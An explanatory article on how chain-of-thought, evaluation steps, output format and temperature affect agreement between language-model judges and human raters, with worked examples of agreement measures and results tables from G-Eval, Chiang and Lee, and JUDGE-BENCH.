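# How Chain-of-Thought and Automatic Prompt Optimization Affect Agreement Between Language-Model Judges and Human Raters

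## How is agreement between a judge and human raters measured?

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores, compares or classifies texts in place of a human rater. Its prompt contains the text, a description of what to look for, and the required format of the verdict. Developers of chatbots, summarizers and translation systems use judges because human ratings are expensive and slow, and because they want to retest a system after every change. A judge is of little use unless its verdicts resemble the ones people would have given. Researchers call this resemblance agreement and measure it on a meta-evaluation dataset, a set of texts that people have already labeled.

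Researchers have tried to raise agreement by making the judge reason and by letting an algorithm write the judge's prompt. Whether either method works depends partly on the measure of agreement and on whose labels the judge is compared with.

### Judges, reasoning and prompt search

A pointwise judge rates one text at a time ("Rate the coherence of this summary from 1 to 5"), while a pairwise judge compares two ("Which answer helps the user more, A or B, or do they tie?"). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of both. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so pairwise judging takes much more computation as systems are added. A pointwise judge can miss a small difference between two good answers, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.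 Pairwise judges also tend to favor whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that the judge writes about the particular item it is scoring, such as "The last sentence repeats the first and nothing links the middle two, so coherence is 2." Evaluation steps are a general procedure, such as "1. Read the article and note its main points. 2. Check whether the summary presents them in a sensible order. 3. Give a score." A model writes these steps once for each criterion, and the judge uses the same steps for every item. They were introduced in G-Eval as "auto chain-of-thought", a confusing name because they contain no reasoning about any particular item. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested the two separately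 and noted that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion already in the prompt.

Automatic prompt optimization changes the wording of the judge's instructions. A program might try fifty wordings of the coherence instruction on 200 summaries with human scores, and keep the wording whose scores come closest to the human ones. The result depends on which measure of agreement defines "closest", because the search keeps the wording that does best on that measure even if it does worse on others.

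### Eight measures on five texts

Suppose people give five summaries the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge never reverses the human order, but it scores the three worst summaries too high.

Pearson's r measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. Writing $h$ and $j$ for the human and judge scores, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum (h-\bar h)(j-\bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum (h-\bar h)^2\,\sum (j-\bar j)^2}}=\frac{5}{\sqrt{10\times 2.8}}=0.94.$$

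Pearson's r does not change if you add a point to every judge score or multiply every score by the same positive number. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks, giving tied texts their average rank, and is 0.95 here. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of texts that the judge and humans order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by a count of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and humans give the same verdict.

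Other measures ask whether the scores themselves match. Exact agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the proportion of samples with identical verdicts, is 40% here, since only the last two texts match. Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.4-0.2}{1-0.2}=0.25,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect if each rater handed out their usual mix of scores at random. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in this case 0.8 of a point.

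Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it can give partial credit for near misses. It equals $1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average distance between raters' scores for the same text and $D_e$ is the average distance between two scores picked at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure distance. Alpha on the five summaries is 0.63 with squared differences and 0.29 if every mismatch counts the same. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when different people have rated different items.

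Now suppose a new prompt removes the leniency but makes the judge swap the scores of two neighboring texts, so that it gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5.

| Measure | Lenient judge (3, 3, 4, 4, 5) | Revised judge (1, 2, 4, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's τ (tau-b) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Exact agreement | 40% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.50 |
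| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All three correlations fall, while every other measure improves. The new prompt would look like a failure if a paper reported only Pearson's r, but would appear to have doubled agreement if it reported only kappa. Which measure is right depends on how the scores will be used. Someone who discards every summary scoring below 3 would keep both bad summaries under the lenient judge, but would discard those two and no others under the revised one.

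Raw percentages need more suspicion than they usually get. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the case of two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. By luck alone they agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. The effect is large on real data too. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human preferences, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that human raters reach an accuracy of 0.827 and an alpha of only 0.478. (Chance is probably not the whole story there. Their accuracy compares raters with a majority vote, which each rater's own vote helped to form.)

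*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in a much easier task, in which thirteen judges marked short answers to trivia questions as right or wrong. Some judges with over 90% agreement gave a system a total score more than 10 points away from the human score. Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that pools both raters' label frequencies, separated the judges much better. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people on more than 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

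### Ties, and the level at which one correlates

A weakness of Kendall's τ is that its value depends on how ties are treated, and judges that score in whole numbers from 1 to 5 produce many ties. The lenient judge above orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, reverses none and ties two. Its τ is 0.80 if the tied pairs stay in the denominator, 0.89 under the common variant tau-b, and a perfect 1.0 if the tied pairs are excluded.

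A worse problem arises when the human raters also tie, because existing variants of τ give the judge no credit for matching their tie. *Ties Matter* (2023) gives an example in which one metric misranks one pair out of 15 and another misranks six, yet the τ variants rate the better metric about equal to the other or even worse. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem if it treats "tie" as a third possible verdict. Because ties affect τ, a change in how the judge's score is obtained can look like a change in its judgment. For example, Chiang and Lee averaged 20 sampled ratings per text, which yields fractional scores and few ties. A single whole-number rating from the same judge would give a different τ.

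Coarse scores cause a second distortion. If a judge gives every summary of an article a 4, the correlation for that group of summaries is undefined, and the group is left out of the average. *Ties Matter* found that sorting one metric's continuous scores into equal-width buckets could greatly raise its average correlation while reducing the number of groups in the average, so the figures before and after bucketing came from different data.

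Correlation with human ratings can be computed at different levels. SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, contains summaries of the same 100 articles by 16 systems. One can compute a single correlation over all 1,600 summaries, or compute one within each article, over its 16 summaries, and average the 100 results. A third option is to average each system's scores over all the articles and correlate the 16 averages. Chiang and Lee report Pearson's r over the whole dataset and Kendall's τ within articles, so even two columns of the same table measure agreement at different levels.

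System-level figures tend to be much higher, because averaging cancels errors on individual texts. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) describes a dialogue metric with a Spearman correlation of 0.42 per response and 1.0 per system. In the trivia study, Mistral 7B had a mediocre pi of 0.66 but ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did (ρ of 0.98), and a crude check for whether the reference answer appears in the response did just as well. Figures from different levels are therefore not comparable. For example, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reports a τ of 0.71 between experts' consistency scores and ROUGE-3, a count of three-word sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries, while GPT-4's τ on the same criterion is 0.42 in Chiang and Lee's recalculation. The ROUGE-3 figure is per system and the GPT-4 figure is within articles, so they don't show that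 ROUGE-3 agrees better with experts.

Item-level figures are the relevant measure of whether a technique improves a judge's verdicts, because a judge can rank systems perfectly and still be unreliable on individual texts.

### The datasets and where their labels come from

For SummEval, five crowd workers and three experts with experience of writing about summarization scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two groups' average scores, so "agreement with humans" on SummEval means agreement with one of these groups, and a judge is unlikely to agree closely with both. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores. Some of that rise reflects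 corrected mistakes and some may reflect experts moving toward the group, as Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. Most systems also average above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation for a judge to track.

Topical-Chat is a corpus of conversations between people, but in work on judges the name usually refers to the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi collected on part of it. They had three raters score six candidate replies to each of 60 conversations, 360 replies in all. All the raters were dialogue researchers, who refined the instructions together after a trial round. Studies of judges mostly use four of the six qualities they rated: naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the fact supplied with it). Of the six replies to each conversation, four came from a single model under different settings and two came from people. The two sets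 of human replies averaged 4.25 and 4.80 for overall quality, while the machine replies averaged 2.8 or less. A judge that could only tell human writing from 2020-era machine writing would therefore correlate well with these raters.

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to math. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. Because all the votes concern the same 80 questions, a prompt tuned on some of them can easily overfit those questions.

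*RewardBench* (2024) was designed to test reward models, which score responses during chatbot training, but its roughly 3,000 pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" response can test a judge just as well. For much of the benchmark, the label comes from how the pair was constructed. The coding pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, the math pairs contrast a reference answer with a model's wrong answer, and many safety pairs contrast a refusal with harmful text.

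The labels in SummEval, Topical-Chat and MT-Bench record raters' opinions, while most of those in RewardBench record which response is correct or which one the designers meant to be better. The two kinds of label overlap somewhat, since a consistency score in SummEval is an opinion about a matter of fact. The distinction matters for chain-of-thought because a judge that works through a calculation before grading it may catch more wrong answers, which would raise its RewardBench score without showing whether it agrees more with people about which of two travel posts is more engaging. A gain on correctness labels should therefore count as a gain in accuracy, and as a gain in agreement with raters only where someone has checked it against raters.

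### Human disagreement as a yardstick

When people disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them, so it makes more sense to compare a judge's agreement rate with the rate between humans than with 100%. On the first turn of MT-Bench, two human raters picked the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. GPT-4, comparing answers in pairs, matched human raters 66% and 85% of the time. It therefore agreed with a random rater slightly more often than another random rater did.

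A judge that tracks the typical opinion will match individuals more often than they match each other, because each of them has quirks, so this result does not show that GPT-4 judged better than people. The 85% also somewhat overstates agreement, since it leaves out every pair on which GPT-4 declared a tie or contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed, and those were presumably the close calls. The human votes were not firm either. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters a GPT-4 judgment that differed from their own, the raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

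For correlations one can put a rough number on the limit. Assume that each rater's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise of the same size for everyone. If two raters correlate at $c$, a judge that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with a single rater at $\sqrt{c}$, and with the average of $k$ raters at

$$\sqrt{\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

Mehri and Eskenazi's raters correlated with one another at 0.49 on naturalness. The highest correlation a judge could reach is then about 0.70 against one rater and 0.86 against the average of three. A judge at this limit would gain 0.16 if the experimenter switched from single ratings to averages, which is more than the gains reported for many prompting techniques.

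In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) correlate single raters' scores with the combined ratings in JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets, and treat the average correlation as an estimated upper bound for a model judge. GPT-4o exceeded this bound on recipe quality, 0.78 against 0.65, which can happen because a judge's ratings may be less noisy than one person's. The measure of human agreement can also be unreliable. For Topical-Chat, Bavaresco and colleagues report an alpha of 0.08 between raters, where Mehri and Eskenazi had found correlations of 0.49 to 0.72. The choice of coefficient alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

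## Did evaluation steps and explanations help the first language-model judges?

In 2023, much of the early work on language-model judges used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave the judge a list of evaluation steps and let it write only a score. Chiang and Lee then removed the steps and asked for explanations instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so their correlations with human ratings are a poor guide to how well a current judge would do. The experiments are still useful because they separate several changes that people tend to lump together as "chain-of-thought".

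### How G-Eval works

A G-Eval prompt opens with a task introduction, which instructs the judge to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. The prompt then gives the criterion, which for coherence consists of a scale from 1 to 5 and a definition under which the sentences should build on one another rather than form a heap of related information. Much of the wording, including a request to keep the document open while reviewing, suits a human rater better than a model.

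To get the evaluation steps, Liu and colleagues add the line "Evaluation Steps:" after the introduction and criterion, and let the model continue. For coherence it wrote three steps:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check whether it covers those points in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues paste these steps into the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", where the judge enters a number next to "Coherence". The judge writes nothing else, so the steps can help only by changing how it interprets the task. In the dialogue prompt for engagingness, the last model-written step is to explain the rating briefly, but the form allows only a score.

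The final part is the way G-Eval turns the judge's output into a score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one. Liu and colleagues noticed that one digit, often 3, tends to dominate on a 5-point scale, and that models give whole numbers even if the prompt requests decimals. Many texts therefore end up with the same score. To separate them, G-Eval multiplies each possible score $s$ by its probability $p(s)$ and adds up the results:

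$$\text{score}=\sum_{s=1}^{5}p(s)\times s.$$

Suppose the judge gives one summary probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10 for the scores 1 to 4, and another summary 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 for the scores 2 to 4. The most likely score is 3 in both cases, but the weighted scores are 2.6 and 3.2.

OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings for each text and used the frequency of each score as its probability. The resulting score is the average of the 20 ratings. This average is somewhat noisy, with a standard error of about 0.13 for the second summary above.

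Weighting helped the weaker model, GPT-3.5, more than GPT-4. It raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation on SummEval from 0.346 to 0.401, and GPT-4's from 0.502 to 0.514. But GPT-4's average Kendall's τ fell from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how τ treats ties among whole-number scores.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Which is better?*, compared exact probabilities with the 20-sample estimate on open models, whose probabilities anyone can read. With a prompt adapted from SummEval's guidelines for human raters, Orca-13B reached a τ of 0.421 using exact probabilities and 0.400 using 20 samples. Using the judge's whole-number scores directly gave a higher τ, 0.447, though Kim and colleagues also suspect that τ favors ties. So the estimate that Liu and colleagues had to use for GPT-4 is probably a little worse than the method they designed, and it isn't clear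 from τ whether either is better than a plain score.

### What the steps added for GPT-4

Liu and colleagues removed parts of G-Eval to see what each contributed. The table gives GPT-4's Spearman correlations with the experts' scores on SummEval, computed within each article, then averaged across articles.

| Version of G-Eval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average | Mean of the four columns |
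|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| No evaluation steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| No probability weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The printed averages do not match the columns, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. The steps added only 0.014 by the printed averages and 0.016 by the recomputed ones, whereas replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the printed average by 0.113. Even without the steps, GPT-4 scored 0.500, compared with 0.474 for UniEval, the best earlier metric in the comparison. The steps therefore account for little of the headline result, although the paper presents them as a main component of the method.

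The discrepancy matters more for the bottom row. Liu and colleagues label it the version without the description, but it also lacks the task introduction and the steps. The fairest comparison is with the version that lacks only the steps. By that comparison, the introduction and criterion together add 0.021 to the printed average and 0.055 to the recomputed one. On either figure, telling the judge what "coherence" means helped more than giving it a procedure for assessing coherence.

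Liu and colleagues report no significance test for the steps. The steps appear to help most on fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.506, but the data for that criterion are the least clear. Chiang and Lee examined the GPT-4 outputs released with the paper and found that the fluency outputs came from a prompt without steps, unlike the outputs for the other three criteria. The released fluency prompt also used a scale from 1 to 3, although the human raters had used one from 1 to 5, and it described fluency quite differently from the raters' instructions. Chiang and Lee also could not reproduce the published correlations from the released outputs and code.

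### The same steps with GPT-3.5

Chiang and Lee therefore ran the comparison again with GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) on SummEval and Topical-Chat. They kept the "scores ONLY" form, averaged 20 ratings for each text, and compared Pearson correlations with and without the steps. They tested significance with William's test, which compares two judges' correlations with the same human scores.

On SummEval, the steps raised the correlation from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, from 0.328 to 0.370 for consistency and from 0.353 to 0.403 for relevance. For fluency they lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319. All four differences were statistically significant, but the test may slightly overstate their significance because the 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles and so aren't fully independent.

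The gain on coherence is much larger than GPT-4's, but it may have little to do with coherence itself. In step 2, the judge checks whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval counts as relevance. Systems that write coherent summaries also tend to select the right content, so a judge that shifts toward scoring overall quality could agree more with the coherence scores without getting better at judging coherence. Chiang and Lee did not test this explanation.

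The fluency steps only tell the judge to read the summary, evaluate its fluency using the criteria provided, and give the rating. Adding them lowered Pearson's r by 0.042 and raised Kendall's τ by 0.026. If instructions with almost no content can shift a correlation that much, a difference of 0.014 between two versions of a prompt is weak evidence that the content of the steps matters.

On Topical-Chat, the steps changed the correlations for naturalness, coherence and engagingness by 0.025 or less, and none of these changes was significant. With only 360 replies, a small effect would not have reached significance. For groundedness (use of the supplied fact), the correlation dropped from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee also tried adding the steps to a prompt that requested an explanation after the score. With that prompt, correlations were 0.030 to 0.046 higher with the steps on three criteria,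 and again lower on groundedness. They conclude that the steps are optional.

More elaborate evaluation steps don't seem to help either. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write longer, more detailed steps for two open judges and two prompts. Agreement with the human scores fell in all four comparisons, mostly by very little. Changing the rest of the prompt had a larger effect. Orca-13B's τ was 0.384 with a prompt adapted from G-Eval and 0.447 with one adapted from the human raters' guidelines.

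### Four ways of asking for the score

Chiang and Lee next left out the steps and changed only the end of the prompt, where the judge learns what to write. They compared four formats:

- **Score only:** the G-Eval form, which permits a number and nothing else.
- **Free text:** a question such as "How coherent is the summary?", with a short gloss and the scale, and no restriction on the answer.
- **Score-first:** a rating, followed on the next line by an explanation.
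- **Explanation-first:** a concise analysis of the text against the criterion, followed by a rating.

The table shows GPT-3.5's Pearson correlations on SummEval. For comparison, it includes the G-Eval version with evaluation steps. The last two columns are simple means over the four criteria.

| Output format | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean Pearson's r | Mean Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
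| Score only, with steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.294 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.215 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| Score-first | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 | 0.358 |
| Explanation-first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 | 0.356 |

These gains are far larger than any from the evaluation steps. With explanation-first, GPT-3.5 reached 0.635 on coherence, above the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from the GPT-4 outputs released with G-Eval. GPT-3.5 was also much cheaper than GPT-4.

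The free-text result surprised Chiang and Lee, who had expected the judge to use its freedom to justify its ratings. Most of its answers were a single number, just as in the score-only format. They infer that what a model is allowed to write matters more than what it actually writes. A simpler possibility is that the question itself helped. The free-text question about coherence repeats the definition (how well the summary's sentences fit together) right before the judge answers, whereas the score-only form has only the word "Coherence" there. Because the two formats differ in both respects, the experiment can't separate the effect of the freedom from that of the reminder.

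Whether it is better for the judge to score first or explain first depends on the criterion and the measure. Explaining first gives a higher Pearson correlation with human ratings on coherence, consistency and fluency, but a lower one on relevance. Kendall's τ, averaged over the criteria, is practically equal for the two orders. Chiang and Lee found no significant advantage for either order and suggested averaging ratings from both.

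They also found that explanation-first judges' correlation with human ratings dropped significantly when the prompt used the mismatched fluency criterion from the G-Eval release. Their explanation is that a judge that analyzes the text first follows the written criterion more closely, so its ratings move away from those of human raters who had different instructions.

The Topical-Chat results are harder to interpret, partly because of what looks like a copying error. Chiang and Lee give Pearson correlations calculated over all 360 replies in one table and within each conversation in another. All four explanation-first figures are identical in the two tables, which is very unlikely for different calculations. They include the paper's most impressive result, a groundedness correlation that seems to double over all the replies, from 0.358 with score only to 0.725 with explanation-first. If 0.725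 is the within-conversation figure, the right baseline is 0.666 and most of the gain disappears. Some improvement on groundedness is probably real, since free text and score-first reached 0.563 and 0.580 over all the replies.

Within conversations, explanations did not help on every criterion. The score-only judge without steps had correlations of 0.507 on coherence and 0.631 on engagingness, compared with 0.472 and 0.610 for the score-first judge and 0.486 and 0.628 for the explanation-first judge. The free-text judge did better than all three on both criteria. Chiang and Lee's advice to "always" ask for an explanation fits their summarization results much better than their dialogue results.

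### Other temperatures and added instructions

The results above use a sampling temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature makes a model's output less random by favoring the most likely options. At temperature $T$, the probability of a score $s$ becomes proportional to $p(s)^{1/T}$, where $p(s)$ is its probability at temperature 1. If a judge gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 4 a probability of 0.4, lowering the temperature to 0.3 changes these to about 0.79 and 0.21. The average of many ratings then moves from 3.4 to 3.2, closer to the most likely whole number, and loses some of the detail that G-Eval relies on.

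Chiang and Lee repeated their SummEval tests at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.3. G-Eval's correlation on coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.394 and then to 0.356, and on relevance from 0.403 to 0.334 and then to 0.263. Score-first stayed between 0.526 and 0.557 on coherence and between 0.485 and 0.509 on relevance. Explanation-first was also fairly stable, except on relevance, where it fell from 0.444 to 0.319 at the lowest temperature. Both formats still correlated better than G-Eval on all four criteria at each temperature.

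They also tried two extra instructions at the start of the prompt. One told the judge to assume that it was a professional, careful human evaluator, recruited and paid for the task. The other described it as a helpful, polite and honest assistant. G-Eval's coherence correlation dropped from 0.450 to 0.308 with the first and 0.325 with the second, while both explanation formats stayed above 0.52. It is odd that telling a judge to be careful lowered its correlation so much, and the drop shows that G-Eval's score-only format was fragile with this model.

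However, Chiang and Lee averaged only 5 ratings per text when they compared temperatures and instructions, against 20 in the original experiment. An average of 5 has twice the standard error, so some of the apparent damage to G-Eval could be sampling noise, though they say that their results barely change beyond 5 samples. The tables also probably contain another copying error, because the four score-first correlations with the "human evaluator" instruction are identical to those at a temperature of 0.7. The ranking of the formats is probably correct, since explanations did better in every comparison, often by more than 0.1, but the evidence that explanations make a judge more robust is weaker.

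The study's results also come from only one judge model and two datasets. Chiang and Lee tried Falcon-40B-Instruct, then the best open model on a public leaderboard, but dropped it because it didn't follow the instructions well enough. They had to write their own Topical-Chat prompts because Liu and colleagues had released only those for SummEval. The main results average 20 ratings, so an explanation-first score combines 20 separate analyses of the same text. Someone who runs the judge once per text may see a smaller benefit, or none.

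### How can a later explanation improve an earlier score?

On SummEval, score-first raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.347 to 0.498, about 85% of the gain from explanation-first. On Kendall's τ it achieved the whole gain. This is puzzling because a score-first judge's explanation cannot improve its rating. A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on the prompt and on what the model has already written. Most of the improvement that one might credit to reasoning therefore appeared even when the judge wrote no reasoning before it scored.

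Score-first differs from score only in its prompt, which also asks for an explanation. The judge reads this request before it gives the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to justify its rating tends to choose one that is easy to justify, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to justify. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it leaves much unexplained.

Free text did about as well as score-first on consistency (0.476 against 0.473) and better on fluency (0.477 against 0.451), even though the free-text prompt didn't ask for an explanation and the judge rarely gave one. So on those two criteria, something other than the need to justify the rating is enough to produce the gain. That need may explain more of the gain on coherence and relevance, where score-first was ahead of free text by 0.097 and 0.185.

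Language models also probably have little difficulty justifying wrong ratings. Kim and colleagues checked Orca-13B's explanations for 36 ratings. Only half were sound, more than a third contained invented details, and 11% did not fit the score. GPT-3.5 may well have done better, but if a model readily invents support for its ratings, asking it to explain them is unlikely to steer it toward ratings that are easy to support.

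The score-only format may have made it harder for GPT-3.5 to apply the criterion, in which case the other formats did better simply by avoiding that problem. Free text, score-first and explanation-first all drop the "scores ONLY" form, and all three beat it on SummEval in every case except free text on relevance. The sharp falls after harmless additions to the prompt also fit this explanation.

In the temperature tests, score-first ratings still had a correlation of 0.548 on coherence at a temperature of 0.3, where a rating is close to the judge's single most likely answer. Asking for an explanation therefore seems to have improved that answer, not merely spread the probabilities more informatively.

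Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, confirmed that asking for reasons can change a score even when the score comes first. They used several GPT models, including the version of GPT-3.5 that Chiang and Lee tested, to rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). With one prompt format, that version of GPT-3.5 gave a mean rating of 4.03 when asked only for a score, 4.66 when it gave the score before the explanation, and 5.78 when it gave the explanation first. The request for reasons also told the model to "point out the issues", which may have made it look for faults before it wrote anything.

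A newer version of GPT-4 didn't follow this pattern, and in another prompt format it gave milder ratings when it had to explain them. The differences between formats also shrank when Chen and colleagues removed special scoring rules from the prompt. They didn't compare the scores with human ratings, and a uniform shift toward harsher scores would leave every correlation unchanged. Their experiment therefore shows that the instruction can affect the score, but not why it would bring GPT-3.5's ratings closer to people's.

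A useful control would be to ask the model for a score followed by something irrelevant, such as a translation of the summary's first sentence. If agreement rose as much as it did when an explanation followed the score, the need to justify the rating could not be the cause.

### Other comparisons of the order

In a test of pairwise judging, language models were more accurate when they wrote their explanation before their scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, paired ChatGPT's and Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions and labeled each pair themselves as a win, tie or loss, using the majority of three votes. The judge saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 10. The standard prompt at the time asked for the scores first, and Wang and colleagues reversed the order because a conclusion cannot draw support from an explanation that follows it.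 GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 52.6%, and GPT-4's from 52.7% to 56.5%.

GPT-4's gain amounts to about three more correct verdicts on 80 questions, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5's gain is more convincing, at six or seven verdicts and an increase in kappa from 0.06 to 0.23, but it started from a very low level and had plenty of room to improve. With the score-first prompt, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on 66 of the 80 pairs when the two answers swapped places. The result is compatible with Chiang and Lee's, since Wang and colleagues used score-first as their baseline and did not test a judge that gives only scores.

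In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) got mixed results on 1,200 of the SummEval summaries. They had GPT-3.5 either write a one-sentence reason and then a score, or pick one of five options without giving a reason. Giving a reason led to higher Spearman correlations with human ratings on consistency (0.423 against 0.343) and relevance (0.448 against 0.384), but lower ones on coherence (0.388 against 0.424) and fluency (0.285 against 0.343).

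This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the no-reasoning judge answered a multiple-choice question whose five options each described what the score means, such as "The majority of the Summary is irrelevant to the Article." This more detailed rubric may be what helped it on coherence and fluency. When Shen and colleagues reworded the definitions of the criteria, the same judge's correlation on relevance fell from 0.384 to 0.240, and its advantage on fluency turned into a small deficit. Rewording the definitions thus changed the results at least as much as reasoning did.

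Unlike Chiang and Lee, Shen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used one output per text. This is closer to the way many people run a judge, and it may be part of why a short explanation brought no consistent gain.

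## On which tasks does chain-of-thought raise agreement?

Most of the 2023 experiments used GPT-3.5 to judge summaries and dialogue, and their results varied by criterion. Later studies cover many more tasks. Chain-of-thought has most clearly raised agreement in marking short physics and math answers, where the judge can work out the right answer itself. On most other tasks the average effect is close to zero, and the same prompt often raises agreement for one judge and lowers it for another.

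### Twenty datasets and nine judges

Bavaresco and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of over 70,000 items that people had already labeled, including summaries, translations, recipes, chatbot replies, toxic prompts and model-written solutions to reasoning problems. The judges mostly received the same instructions as the human raters. The standard prompt added an instruction to pick one of the permitted answers without explaining it. The chain-of-thought prompt instead added an instruction to think step by step and end with a sentence of the form "Therefore, [label] is correct".

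Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought does not reliably improve agreement. They tested eleven models with the standard prompt and nine of those with chain-of-thought as well, leaving out two to save computing time. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ for ratings on a scale and with Cohen's kappa for categories. The table, based on their appendix, shows agreement for two of the strongest judges without and with chain-of-thought, and the average change across all nine models.

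| Task and dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Average change, nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, adversarial pairs (LLMBar) | kappa | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.92 | +0.01 |
| Instruction following, natural pairs (LLMBar) | kappa | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.86 | +0.03 |
| Validity of logical arguments (Inferential strategies) | kappa | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.40 | +0.03 |
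| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.70 | +0.05 |
| Math solutions, categories (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | kappa | 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.52 | −0.25 |
| Math solutions, ratings (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | ρ | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Translation, Chinese to English (WMT 2020) | ρ | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.44 | +0.09 |
| Translation, English to German (WMT 2020) | ρ | 0.63 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.44 | +0.05 |
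| Summary quality (SummEval) | ρ | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Summary quality (NewsRoom) | ρ | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Recipe quality (Recipe-generation) | ρ | 0.78 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.64 | +0.02 |
| Reply quality (Topical-Chat) | ρ | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.28 → 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a phone call (Switchboard) | ρ | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.48 | −0.11 |
| Toxicity and jailbreaking (ToxicChat) | kappa | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.41 → 0.37 | −0.02 |

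Many of the averages are small because gains and losses cancel. On Switchboard, for example, chain-of-thought lowered Mixtral-8x7B's correlation with human ratings from 0.56 to 0.07 but raised Starling-7B's from 0.13 to 0.35. Across the 15 sets of graded ratings, it changed the mean correlation by between −0.06 and +0.04 for eight of the nine judges. GPT-4o's correlation rose on only one of the 15, SummEval, and fell on ten.

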